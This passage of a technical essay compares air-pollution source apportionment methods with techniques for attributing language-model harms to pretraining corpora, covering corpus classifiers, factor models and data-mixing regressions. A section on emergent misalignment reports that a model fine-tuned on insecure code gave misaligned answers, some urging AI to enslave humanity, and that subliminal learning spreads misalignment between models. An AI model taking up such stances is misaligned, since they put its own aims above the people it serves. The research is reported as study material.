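CMB assumes that the composition of each source's emissions stays constant. For text, this means that the classifier should find the same patterns in a model's code-like text as in real code. Luo and colleagues call this the label-shift assumption. The proportions of the corpora can differ between the training text and the model's own text, but the patterns typical of each corpus must stay the same.

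Mansour and Heckel provide good evidence that text from a model without post-training can reveal which dataset it was trained on. They trained a classifier to distinguish three filtered web datasets, and it correctly identified the source of 89.8% of the original texts. It was almost as accurate, at 89.2%, on text written by three models, each trained on one of the datasets. However, such classifiers rely partly on surface features. When a language model rewrote texts from two web datasets and removed unnecessary formatting, the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate them fell from 87.4% to 66.0%, where guessing would give 50%.

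Post-training causes a more serious problem, because it changes how a model writes. When Mansour and Heckel gave assistant models a single token, the models replied with greetings and offers of help, which reveal little about pretraining. They then gave several assistants the same ordinary requests, and a small classifier could hardly tell DeepSeek-V3's replies from GPT-4o's. They suggest that DeepSeek may have trained its model partly on GPT-4o's replies. Profiles may therefore help identify post-training data, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that extensive post-training may distort their estimates of the pretraining mixture. Most models the public uses have had such training.

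The assumption that different kinds of text add up holds well for the classifier's averages. If 80% of a model's texts are like web pages and 20% are like code, the averages combine in the same proportions. But the resulting weights describe the text the model writes, and Luo and colleagues distinguish them from the mixture weights in training. A model may write web-like text more often than its training mixture would suggest, and solving the equations cannot correct for this.

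The list of sources must also be complete, and LLMSurgeon lacks CMB's check against the total mass. Its weights always sum to one, so the share of an unlisted corpus goes to the listed ones and leaves no gap. This may have happened with Olmo 3. Luo and colleagues give its true mixture as 12.6% books and 2.6% Stack Exchange, but the pretraining mixture that Ettinger and colleagues published lists neither. It lists 13.6% science PDFs and 2.56% mathematical web pages, which Luo and colleagues probably put in the closest available categories. LLMSurgeon estimated books at 3.4%, perhaps partly because scientific papers do not read like books.

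CMB needs linearly independent profiles, but those of text corpora are often nearly dependent, as when one web dataset is a filtered version of another. It also needs at least as many species as sources. LLMSurgeon has one label for each corpus, so it only just meets this requirement. Without extra equations, a wrong set of weights can fit perfectly, as happened when wood smoke was mistaken for vehicle exhaust. Watson and colleagues recommend having at least six more species than sources. The Forest Encyclopedia notes that the extra species give the analyst an internal check.

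An auditor could build the same check for text by measuring more features than there are corpora. Many weak features are available. Mansour and Heckel found that web datasets differ in formatting, vocabulary and subject matter, and that word frequencies alone could separate two of them 63% of the time.

Finally, CMB assumes that errors are random and uncorrelated. Generating more text reduces the random error in LLMSurgeon's averages, but it doesn't remove the bias that a poorly chosen prompt introduces into all the texts.

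### Why harm does not carry over

These problems all concern the estimate of the mixture, but apportioning harm raises a deeper one. CMB works because matter is conserved, so the silicon on the filter is the same silicon that left the road. Training has no equivalent, because a model learns from text but very little of what it writes is copied. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced more than 26,000 answers to moral questions back to training data and found only about 3% verbatim overlap.

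A model's harmful output need not copy, or even resemble, the training data that caused it. The clearest evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In the insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues, the retrained GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026). It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity.

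An analyst who ran a corpus classifier on those answers would probably assign them to web pages or fiction, because they contain no code. The analyst would then attribute little or none of the harm to the insecure code, although training on it produced the change. This error would remain even with a perfect classifier, since the answers resemble fiction more than code.

The same kind of code can also have different effects depending on the reason given for it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier account of the work, Betley reports that adding a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security, prevented the misalignment. The datasets with and without this reason contain the same kind of flawed code, so their profiles may be very similar, but only the one without it makes the model misbehave.

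In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful responses on three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) for four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising). They trained a separate model on each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring would be more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text. A classifier that relies on subject matter would therefore attribute the misbehaviour to the wrong training data.

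Training data can also lower the harm rate. When Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good responses from a single combination of subject and task, misalignment usually fell almost to zero, whichever combination had caused it. LLMSurgeon's weights are never negative, so they cannot represent a corpus that reduces harm.

In subliminal learning, a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the text has nothing to do with them. Askin and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model trained on number sequences from an owl-loving model came to prefer owls, and other models became misaligned in the same way. In their own experiments, misalignment spread even when the student model wrote all the text itself and the teacher model only scored it.

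CMB can account for ammonium nitrate, which forms in the air, by listing it as a compound, but this doesn't show how much of its nitrogen came from farms and how much from exhaust pipes. Watson and colleagues note that, with enough measurements and knowledge of the chemistry, analysts can adjust the source profiles for the reactions and trace the compound back to its emitters. Doing the same for a language model would require a theory that predicts what behaviour a given body of text will produce. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that such a theory would have to go far beyond the resemblance between the text and the behaviour.

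LLMSurgeon therefore estimates an exposure share, even when the corpus consists of harmful text. Luo and colleagues tested this case by training three GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens each. They replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the mixture with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset made for testing models for toxic language, and added a "toxic" label to the classifier. The estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7%, which are in the right order but two to three points too high. The test included no model trained without toxic text, so we can't tell whether the method would have found some there too. If it overestimates by the same amount at zero, it could not distinguish a clean mixture from one with 2% toxic text.

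Luo and colleagues give no harm rates for the three models, so the test does not show whether more exposure made them more toxic. They recommend using the estimate alongside direct tests of the models' output, as a way to decide which models to test first that takes few resources.

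## Factor models, which infer the sources as well as their shares

A factor model takes many samples and looks for a few profiles that, mixed in different proportions, would reproduce them all. Unlike chemical mass balance (CMB) and LLMSurgeon, it doesn't need a list of sources or a profile for each. Air-pollution scientists use factor models where nobody has measured the local sources. For language models, they might reveal a source of harm that doesn't match any named corpus. The main difficulty is that many sets of profiles usually fit the same samples equally well, and each set gives different shares.

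### Positive matrix factorization

Paatero and Tapper introduced positive matrix factorization (PMF) in 1994. It starts from a table of measurements, X, with a row for each sample and a column for each chemical species. The model is

X = GF + E,

or, for species j in sample i,

xᵢⱼ = Σₖ gᵢₖfₖⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

Each row of F is the profile of one inferred source, or factor. Each row of G lists how much each factor contributed to one sample, and E contains the errors. For a single sample, this is the CMB equation with the profiles also unknown.

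The software looks for the G and F that make

Q = Σᵢ Σⱼ (eᵢⱼ / sᵢⱼ)²

as small as possible, with no negative entries in either. Here sᵢⱼ is the estimated error of that particular measurement. The first version of the method worked by turns: it held F fixed and solved for G, then held G fixed and solved for F, and repeated this until the results settled. Later programs adjust both together.

Analysts can keep poor data without letting it distort the result by giving each measurement its own error estimate. *A Guide to Positive Matrix Factorization* (Hopke, 2021) describes a scheme that replaces each missing value with the geometric mean for that chemical species and assigns it an error of 400%.

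The software calculates the profiles and contributions, but the analyst chooses the number of factors. The analyst can't base this choice on Q alone, because Q keeps falling as factors are added. Hopke recommends stopping when another factor hardly improves the fit. He also recommends repeating the calculation from about five random starting points, because with the wrong number of factors, different starting points often give different answers. Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002) report in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models* that, in practice, analysts try several numbers and choose the solution that "appears most useful".

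The analyst also has to name the factors, and might decide, for example, that one rich in silicon and calcium is soil. In *Methods for estimating uncertainty in PMF solutions*, Brown, Eberly and colleagues (2015) applied PMF to 642 samples of fine particles from Sacramento, after discarding nine affected by fireworks. They tried five, six and seven factors. Chlorine helped to identify a factor only in the solutions with six or seven factors, and sodium only in the one with seven, so the list of sources depended partly on how many factors were chosen in advance.

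### Why different profiles fit equally well

Paatero and colleagues show in one line why the answer is not unique. Let T be any square matrix that has an inverse, with as many rows as there are factors. Then

(GT)(T⁻¹F) = G(TT⁻¹)F = GF.

Replacing G with GT and F with T⁻¹F therefore changes neither the errors nor Q. The new pair is an equally good solution as long as it has no negative entries. Analysts call this change a rotation, and they use the term "rotational ambiguity" for the freedom to make it.

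Suppose 80% of the sentences in corpus A are formal and 20% informal, so its profile is (0.8, 0.2), and corpus B has the opposite profile, (0.2, 0.8). An analyst who doesn't know these profiles has many samples of text, each a blend of the two corpora. Between 35% and 65% of the sentences in each sample are formal. If a fraction x of a sample's sentences are formal, A's true share of the sample is (x − 0.2)/0.6. For the most formal sample, where x is 0.65, A's share is 75%.

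The profiles (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) fit just as well. With them the share is (x − 0.3)/0.4, so the 75% becomes 87.5%. The matrix T, which has 1.25 on its diagonal and −0.25 elsewhere, turns the shares (0.75, 0.25) into (0.875, 0.125). Many other pairs of profiles also reproduce every sample exactly.

| Formal sentences in A and B | A's share of the most formal sample | A's share of a sample that is half formal |
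|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (true) | 75% | 50% |
| 70% and 30% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 65% and 35% | 100% | 50% |
| 100% and 35% | 46% | 23% |
| 65% and 0% | 100% | 77% |

Collecting a million more samples between 35% and 65% would not narrow these ranges, and neither would measuring the samples more precisely.

Ronald Henry argued in 1987 that factor models of this kind are ill-posed, meaning that they have no unique solution. *EPA Unmix 6.0 Fundamentals & User Guide* (Norris, Vedantham and colleagues, 2007), which Henry co-wrote, attributes this to a shortage of equations. Collecting more data does not remove the shortage. With p factors, T contains p² numbers that the data cannot determine. Of these, p only change the factors' units, which leaves p² − p that matter. In the example there are two, the proportions of formal sentences in A and in B. With seven factors there are 42. Requiring positive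 entries limits these numbers but seldom fixes them.

PMF software still reports a single solution. The widely used program PMF2 penalizes entries near zero, and Paatero and colleagues explain that this tends to place its solution in the middle of the possible range. The FPEAK setting moves the solution in either direction. Hopke finds that positive FPEAK values usually give more realistic profiles, but no theory determines which value is right. A safer use of FPEAK is to find how far the solution can move. Newer software also estimates this by resampling the data and displacing individual profile entries.

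### What makes the answer unique

In the example, the two profiles can move closer together until they reach the most extreme samples, and further apart until one of their entries reaches zero. The answer is unique only if neither movement is possible. If some samples came entirely from A and others entirely from B, the profiles could not move closer. If A also contained no informal sentences and B no formal ones, they could not move apart either. With enough zeros in both G and F, the ban on negative entries makes the solution unique, but Hopke describes this as rare.

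Analysts can instead add outside knowledge to the model. A study of Hong Kong's air found sulphate in almost every factor, which seemed implausible. Forcing the sulphate towards zero in several factors barely worsened the fit. Analysts can also set a factory's contribution to zero in samples from a week when it was on strike.

Fixing one source's profile also narrows the range of possible shares. If the analyst in the example knows that 80% of A's sentences are formal but knows nothing about B, A's share of the most formal sample must lie between 67% and 81%. Without that knowledge, it could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. This approach combines CMB, where all the profiles are known, with PMF, where none are. Paatero and colleagues expected such combinations to work better than either method alone, but warned that an analyst who uses a fact to steer the solution can't use it again to check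 the result.

Another method, Unmix, which Norris and colleagues describe, assumes that for each source, some samples contain little or none of it. With three sources, the samples can be plotted as points inside a triangle whose corners are the three profiles. Along each side of the triangle, one source is missing. Unmix fits a line to the points along each side and takes the corners where the lines meet as the profiles, so it can find a source's profile even if no sample comes from that source alone. When the data have no clear edges, Unmix may return no solution. Norris and colleagues consider this an advantage, because most methods give no warning when the data can't support a reliable answer.

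Mathematicians have studied a stricter condition called separability, under which each source has at least one perfectly pure sample. Jin and Datta (2025), in *Identification in source apportionment using geometry*, relax it. They require only that each source sometimes comes arbitrarily close to being the only one present, and they prove that the percentage of each pollutant due to each source is then identifiable. For source k and pollutant j, this percentage is

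φₖⱼ = μₖHₖⱼ / Σₗ μₗHₗⱼ,

where μₖ is the source's average emissions and Hₖⱼ is the amount of the pollutant per unit of emissions.

These percentages do not depend on the units of measurement, but the profiles often do. Jin and Datta give the example of a source that produces 1,000 micrograms of particles per cubic metre for every 100 parts per billion of carbon monoxide. If the analyst scales the profile to add up to one, particles make up 91% of it. Measuring the particles in milligrams reduces that to 1%. The same problem would arise with harm rates, which have no common scale. Reporting a separate percentage for each harm avoids this problem.

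Jin and Datta's proof does not cover measurement error, and it assumes that the number of sources is known and that near-pure samples exist. An analyst who wrongly assumed such samples existed in the formal-and-informal example would choose the profiles (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65) and report a share of 100% instead of 75%. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the samples when there are only two sources, but with three or more, sharp edges in the data are some evidence that the inferred sources are real.

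### Two versions for language models

Researchers can apply PMF to harm by letting each row of X represent a model, each column a harmful behaviour, and each entry a harm rate. A factor is then a pattern of harms that rise and fall together, and G records how strongly each model shows it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study of safety benchmarks had a similar design. None of its traits represented a corpus, and one of them, strictness in refusing, probably reflects post-training more than pretraining. For the factors to reflect corpora, the models would need to differ only in their training mixtures.

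Existing training mixtures are too alike for this, so models trained on them would resemble the samples that were all between 35% and 65% formal. Researchers can solve this problem more easily than air-pollution scientists can, because they can create a pure sample by training a model on a single corpus. But they could afford to do this only with small models, which may not show some harmful behaviours.

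The number of behaviours also limits how many corpora PMF can separate. With eight behaviours, it can separate at most eight corpora, and usually fewer. Like LLMSurgeon, PMF also cannot represent a corpus that lowers a harm rate.

In the other version, each row is a text that a model has written and each column is a feature of the text, such as the frequency of a word. Researchers can easily generate thousands of rows. Many would be nearly pure, since a model often writes only a computer program or only a recipe, so the profiles should be easier to determine. But the result, like LLMSurgeon's, is a share of exposure, not of harm. Harm rates are the right quantity to divide, but a table of them has far fewer rows and columns from which to infer the sources.

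In an early attempt to treat attribution as factorization, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Training Dataset Attribution via In-Context Learning*, used a different table. Its columns were yes-or-no questions. In the first row the model answered them unaided, and in each of the other rows it first received extracts from one candidate dataset. They assumed that the unaided answers were a blend,

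p = π₀p₀ + π₁p₁ + … + πₖpₖ,

where p is the probability of answering "yes", p₀ comes from general knowledge, and each of the others comes from one dataset. Extracts from a dataset were supposed to give that dataset all the weight except π₀. Only the answers are observed, so both the weights and the separate probabilities have to be inferred.

Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge that this problem has many solutions, and they chose among them by favouring equal weights and probabilities near one half. With exact data and enough varied questions, the relative weights of the datasets could be calculated without these preferences, because the equations imply that the unaided answers are a weighted average of the answers given with extracts. The general-knowledge weight, π₀, would remain undetermined. The equations also leave out any effect that arises only from two datasets together.

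The tests covered four assistant models. The method gave about 60% of the weight to BoolQ, a public set of questions that the models had probably seen, and between 38% and 48% to FakeQ, an altered copy of BoolQ designed so that no model could have seen it. Fotouhi and colleagues regard FakeQ's weight as sensitivity to its resemblance to BoolQ, but the weight is badly wrong as an estimate of what the models learned from FakeQ. One likely reason is that the method gives weight to a dataset whose extracts leave the answers unchanged, and extracts can do that without having been in the training data. A third dataset, on the 2024 Olympics, received 10% to 16%, close to the 14% that equal weights would give. After two of the models had trained on it, its weight rose to more than 80%, so the method does respond to training.

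### Corpora as blends of inferred kinds of text

In *Domain2Vec*, Zhang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) infer the sources by grouping documents. They collected more than a billion documents from over 100 sources and used a language model to turn each English or Chinese document into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program then sorted these documents into 120 English and 120 Chinese groups. They divided the code by programming language into another 20 groups. They call the 260 groups meta-domains.

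They next trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a document belongs to each meta-domain. To describe a new dataset, they run the classifier on 1,000 of its documents and average the results. The dataset becomes a list of 260 weights that add up to one. If the list for corpus i is vᵢ and its mixture weight is wᵢ, a whole training mixture has the description

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

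Clustering avoids rotational ambiguity by treating every document as a pure sample of one meta-domain. That is a strong assumption for documents such as programming tutorials, which mix code with explanation. Researchers must still choose the number of meta-domains, and Zhang and colleagues say that the ideal way to construct them is not yet known. Their classifier identifies the correct meta-domain for 74.7% of test documents, and they average its probabilities without LLMSurgeon's correction for confusion between meta-domains.

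The descriptions nevertheless contain useful information. Zhang and colleagues used them to rank six mixtures of two datasets by how well models trained on each would predict text from 20 other collections. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and random guessing scored 0.05. They also trained 10,500 small models on different mixtures and fitted equations relating the descriptions to the models' prediction errors. On new mixtures, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation above 0.9. These tests did not examine whether the same descriptions would predict harm rates.

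Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to the parts of the Pile, a training collection, and found that each part had a distinctive distribution over the meta-domains. A named corpus is therefore often a mix of several kinds of text, and one kind of text can occur in many corpora.

### From a factor to a named corpus

Suppose an analyst studying harm rates finds a factor that raises deception and threats together, and names it "villain stories". These stories appear in novels, in film reviews on the web and in role-play on forums. If they all teach the model the same behaviour, the factor will vary with the total amount of villain stories in the mixture, whichever corpora they come from. In the hypothetical mixture below, the remaining corpora contain no villain stories.

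| Corpus | Mixture weight | Villain stories as a share of the corpus | Share of all villain stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 75% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Fiction | 2% | 8% | 32% |
| Forum archive | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Villain stories are 20 times as concentrated in fiction as in the web pages, but deleting the fiction would remove less than a third of them. The last column also measures only shares of exposure. Using it to divide the harm would assume that a film review contributes as much to the harm per word as a novel does.

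In air-pollution research, too, a factor may not correspond to a particular emitter. Norris and colleagues note that "source" in Unmix means a type of source, which may include several sites. Henry, Spiegelman and colleagues (1997), in *Reported emissions of organic gases are not consistent with observations*, tried to connect factors to named plants in Houston. They inferred the factors from 2,541 hourly measurements of organic gases. For each of three industrial factors, they found the wind direction when the factor was strongest, then compared the factor's composition with the emissions reported by companies upwind.

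Only the smallest of the three factors matched reported emissions. It was strongest when the wind blew from a Bayer plant, and its composition was consistent with the plant's reported emissions, which were about half xylenes. The largest factor came from the direction of a refinery but did not resemble petrol, and the refinery had listed 83% of its emissions as unidentified. Henry and colleagues concluded that the companies' reports were inaccurate. A second method gave nearly the same factors, but it started from the first method's results, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems.

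Tying the villain factor to the fiction corpus would take similar evidence from outside the factor model. If fiction is the source, the harmful behaviours should become more common as the weight of fiction rises across otherwise similar models, or soon after fiction enters the mixture during a single run. Tracing villain-like features inside the model to particular training documents could add support. The most direct check is to train a model without the fiction corpus. If the factor is just as strong in that model, the web pages and forums are enough to produce it.

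## Regressing harm rates on the mixtures of many training runs

Training a model without the fiction corpus tests one change to one mixture. Developers can learn more by training many small models on deliberately different mixtures, measuring each model, and fitting a formula that predicts the measurement from each corpus's share of the mixture. The formula estimates the effect of other changes to the mixture, including untested ones. Air-pollution scientists can't do this because they can't rerun a city's winter with half the wood stoves. Researchers have developed the method quickly since 2024, but they have used it to predict how well models learn. No published study appears to have fitted a harm rate to the shares of several corpora.

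### The data mixing law

The outcome in most of this work is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) first trained models on five mixtures of web pages and GitHub code, with between 25% and 75% code. They subtracted a constant from the loss on each kind of text, and the logarithm of the result fell linearly as that text's share of the mixture rose.

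They then trained models on 32 mixtures of three corpora and compared four formulas that extend this pattern. They fitted each formula to 24 of the mixtures and tested it on the other eight. The one they chose is

lossᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼrⱼ),

where rⱼ is the mixture weight of corpus j and lossᵢ is the loss on text of type i. The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture can remove, and kᵢ sets the scale of the rest. The coefficient tᵢⱼ describes how corpus j affects the prediction of text i, and a negative value means that it helps. On the eight test mixtures, the average error for code was 0.04, compared with 0.88 for a guess halfway between the highest and lowest losses. A formula with more coefficients did only slightly better.

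Suppose that for code, c is 1, k is 2, and t is −2 for the code corpus and 0 for web pages. Raising the weight of code from 10% to 50% lowers the loss from 2.64 to 1.74, but raising it again to 90% lowers the loss only to 1.33. Because the weights sum to one, adding the same number to every t and reducing k to match would leave every prediction unchanged. Only the differences between the t values matter, so the formula describes swaps between corpora, which suits the definition of impact.

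### Replacing the loss with a harm rate

A harm rate, h, must lie between 0 and 1, and the exponential formula does not guarantee that. The standard remedy is a logistic link, which fits the logarithm of the odds, h/(1 − h), instead of the rate. The statistician Henry Scheffé worked out a suitable formula for mixtures in 1958, for experiments on blended materials. Combining the two gives

log[h/(1 − h)] = Σⱼ bⱼwⱼ + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ,

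where wⱼ is again a mixture weight. Each bⱼ is the log-odds of harm for a model trained on corpus j alone. Each bᵢⱼ is an interaction, the part of the joint effect of two corpora that their separate effects do not explain. The formula needs no constant, because the weights sum to one. It needs no squared weights either, because w₁² equals w₁ minus the products of w₁ with each of the other weights.

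Suppose a model trained only on web pages has log-odds of harm of −3 (a harm rate of 4.7%), and one trained only on a forum archive has log-odds of −1 (26.9%). Without an interaction, a model trained on an equal mixture has log-odds of −2 and a harm rate of 11.9%. An interaction coefficient of 4 adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 to the log-odds, which makes this model as harmful as the one trained only on the forum archive. Even without the interaction, the mixture's 11.9% is below the 15.8% average of the two separate rates, so corpora that don't interact on the log-odds scale can still interact when the analyst measures harm in percentage points.

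Including the pairwise terms requires many more training runs, since m corpora have m(m − 1)/2 pairs. In *Olmix*, the method behind Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested how many runs it takes to fit a version of the exponential formula with m + 1 coefficients. They recommend at least three runs per coefficient. The table applies the same ratio to the harm formulas.

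| Formula | Coefficients, 6 corpora | Runs, 6 corpora | Coefficients, 17 corpora | Runs, 17 corpora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, for loss | 7 | 21 | 18 | 54 |
| Logistic, no pairwise terms | 6 | 18 | 17 | 51 |
| Logistic, all pairwise terms | 21 | 63 | 153 | 459 |

These counts are probably too low for harm, which is noisier than loss, but training that many models is feasible. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fitted losses using 512 small models trained on mixtures of 17 corpora. Ye and colleagues needed about 28 processor-hours to train a model with 70 million parameters and 168 for one with 410 million. At $2 per processor-hour, 459 runs would cost about $26,000 at the smaller size and $154,000 at the larger.

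An analyst could use fewer training runs by assuming that most interactions between corpora are zero. Ye and colleagues found some support for this in their loss data, where most corpora had little effect on the prediction of other kinds of text. Interactions may matter more for harm, because one corpus might teach a model what abuse looks like while another teaches it to follow instructions, and a harmful reply may need both.

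### Choosing the mixtures

The simplest way to choose mixtures is at random. Zhang and colleagues drew the weights for the 10,500 small models in Domain2Vec from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Their predictions improved as they added runs. But their 260 kinds of text form 33,670 pairs, so 10,500 runs would not be enough to fit a term for every pair.

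Zhang and colleagues expected the number of training runs that earlier methods need to grow with the square of the number of corpora. In the Olmix experiments, Chen and colleagues tested this with 6, 12, 18 and 24 groups of web pages and found that the number of runs needed grew only in proportion to the number of groups. Their formula has no pairwise terms, so this result may not hold for a harm formula that includes them.

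Random mixtures are a poor way to study a small corpus. Developers usually centre them on the natural proportions of the data, so the weight of a forum archive that makes up 2% of the text hardly varies. Suppose that weight has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across the runs. An experimenter could instead leave the archive out of half the runs and give it a weight of 20% in the other half, which raises the standard deviation to 10 points. If the log-odds of harm are linear in the weight, the standard error of the estimated slope is then five times smaller, and the random design would need 25 times as many runs to match it. A few runs at 10% would show whether the relationship is linear.

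Scheffé's own design trains one model on each corpus alone and one on an equal blend of each pair. The coefficients then follow by arithmetic. If y₁ and y₂ are the log-odds for two corpora and y₁₂ is the value for their blend, the interaction is

b₁₂ = 4y₁₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂.

In the web-and-forum example, this gives −4 + 6 + 2 = 4, as it should. The design uses one run per coefficient, so no runs are left over to check the fit. It also relies on models trained entirely on code or entirely on forum posts, which may behave unlike any model a developer would release. A more realistic version replaces "corpus j alone" with a blend of 80% current mixture and 20% corpus j, which keeps all the runs close to the mixture the developer wants to change.

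Researchers on data mixing have started to choose deliberately which mixtures to sample. Ye and colleagues repeatedly halved each corpus's weight from its maximum, so that the losses would be evenly spread. They trained 40 models with 70 million parameters each, found the 20 mixtures whose results best predicted all 40, and used only those 20 for larger models. They describe this as a simple rule and call for better-justified designs. In the Olmix experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual results on held-out mixtures was 0.84 when Chen and colleagues centred the sample on a mixture they already thought good, and 0.66 when they centred it on a poor one. Leaving some groups of data out of some runs also helped when the groups were web page topics, but not when they were separate sources.

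Another way to save money is to get more data from each run. *RegMix* uses only the loss at the end of training. *RegMix-D* (2026) reports that using the loss throughout each run produced better mixtures from 128 runs than *RegMix* found with 512. Testing for harm at several points in training would also take little compute, though successive measurements of the same model are not independent evidence.

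### From small models to large ones

A regression on small models is useful only if the corpora affect large models in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues ranked six mixtures of two datasets using models with 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. But those mixtures were 20 percentage points apart, which makes them easy to rank. When Ye and colleagues compared 20 mixtures of more corpora, they could find only 10 that kept the same order across model sizes.

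The small models need enough parameters to rank mixtures reliably. Chen and colleagues compared the rankings from models of several sizes with those from billion-parameter models. The correlation was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for those with one million. Reliability also depends on the outcome used to rank the mixtures. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) reports tests of 55 mixtures at several model sizes. Models with 70 million parameters ranked the mixtures well by their loss on one web corpus, but much less well by three average losses at once.

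Some recent formulas include model size directly. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, predict loss from the size of the model, the number of training tokens and the weights together. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, treat a model's parameters as a limited capacity that training divides among several inferred kinds of text. Their formula is

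loss = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / (qᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ),

where M is the size of the model and qᵢ is the fraction of the training text that belongs to kind i. Since each kind has its own exponent βᵢ, a larger model improves faster on some kinds than on others, and the best mixture changes with size.

Li and colleagues fitted this law to models with up to 7 billion parameters (150 million active per token), then used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion active). The resulting model averaged 53.2% on seven benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for one trained on a mixture optimised on small models without adjusting for size. The best mixtures for larger models had more general knowledge and less mathematics and code.

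These shifts would be a serious problem for a harm regression, because a developer who found that code slightly raised the harm rate of small models could not assume that it would do so in a large one. Li and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their work on sampling. They compared five ways of dividing a fixed budget among model sizes and predicted most accurately when they prioritized the smallest and largest sizes. The large models constrain the extrapolation, and the small ones need little enough compute to cover many mixtures.

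### Why the laws hold

The mixing laws began as curves that happened to fit. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, derive a similar pattern from two mechanisms. The first is competition for capacity. A model can learn only so many skills, so giving more weight to one corpus makes its rarer skills worth learning and pushes out those of other corpora. The second is noise, which falls as the model sees more examples of a skill. Their formula for the loss on corpus i is

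lossᵢ = cᵢxᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ(Dhᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ.

Here D is the number of training tokens and hᵢ is the weight of corpus i, so Dhᵢ is the amount of text from that corpus. xᵢ is the number of skills from corpus i that the model learns, which depends on the weights of all the corpora. The other symbols are constants.

Dai and Zheng tested the formula on 64 models with a billion parameters each, trained on mixtures of 17 corpora. Its average error on held-out mixtures was 1.5%, compared with 7.0% for the exponential law, and it needed 85 coefficients instead of 323. Its advantage was smaller in absolute terms, with an average error of 0.034 compared with 0.059 for the exponential law.

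The theory assumes that corpora share common content, such as grammar and basic logic, but no rare content. Dai and Zheng acknowledge that real corpora overlap more than this. They generated artificial data in which the corpora shared up to 40% of the rare skills, and the formula still predicted the losses accurately. They explain that a shared skill stays about equally frequent when weight moves from one corpus to another, so its effect on the loss is almost constant.

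Overlap therefore causes little trouble when the aim is to predict loss, but it is a problem when the aim is to apportion harm. Harmful material is often rare and spread over several corpora, like the hypothetical villain stories. If moving weight among those corpora leaves the total number of villain stories unchanged, the harm rate may not change either. The regression will then correctly estimate that each swap has little effect, but the harm itself will be counted in a part of the formula that is the same for every mixture.

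The theory also suggests that harm may vary less smoothly than loss. In its simplest version, a model either learns a skill or does not, and the loss changes gradually only because it averages over many skills. If a harmful behaviour depends on just one or two skills, the harm rate could jump at a certain mixture weight. A smooth formula fitted to runs on both sides of the jump would put the change in the wrong place.

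### Why harm is harder to fit than loss

Researchers who work on mixtures have seldom measured harm. Chen and colleagues note in their survey that mixtures dominated by narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder, but the methods they review usually target loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), which proposes a way to reweight corpora during training, warns that reweighting may change the influence of harmful content but does not test the effect. *AutoMixAlign* (2025) includes harmlessness among the goals of a mixture, but only for post-training data.

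*MixtureVitae* (2025) reports three safety tests of models that differ only in their pretraining dataset.

| Dataset | Toxigen | Do-Not-Answer | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixtureVitae | 8.1% | 28.2% | 86.9% |
| Comma | 9.0% | 24.7% | 92.1% |
| Common Corpus (English) | 12.8% | 21.6% | 70.6% |
| Nemotron-HQ-CC | 10.2% | 21.0% | 85.8% |

The figures are the percentages of attempts that drew a harmful response. The model trained on Common Corpus was the worst on Toxigen, a test of hateful language, and the best on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. A regression would therefore need separate coefficients for each harm. We can't estimate them from these four results, which compare whole datasets rather than different weightings of the same corpora.

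Many harmful behaviours are also almost absent from small models, which makes their rates hard to estimate. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 prompts will produce no harmful responses more than a third of the time. An analyst would need about 160 times as many prompts to estimate the log-odds as precisely as at a harm rate of 20%. A model too small to explain how to make a weapon will look safe on a test of that behaviour whatever its training mixture, so a regression on such models would show no effect from any corpus.

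Chen and colleagues faced a similar problem when they developed Olmix, because tiny models can't solve most math or coding problems. They measured how much probability each model gave to a correct answer written in advance, rather than counting correct answers. An analyst could do the same with a harmful reply, which would give a usable number even for a model that never writes such a reply. But the number could mislead, because a model trained on more forum text may give a higher probability to an abusive post simply because it predicts all forum posts better.

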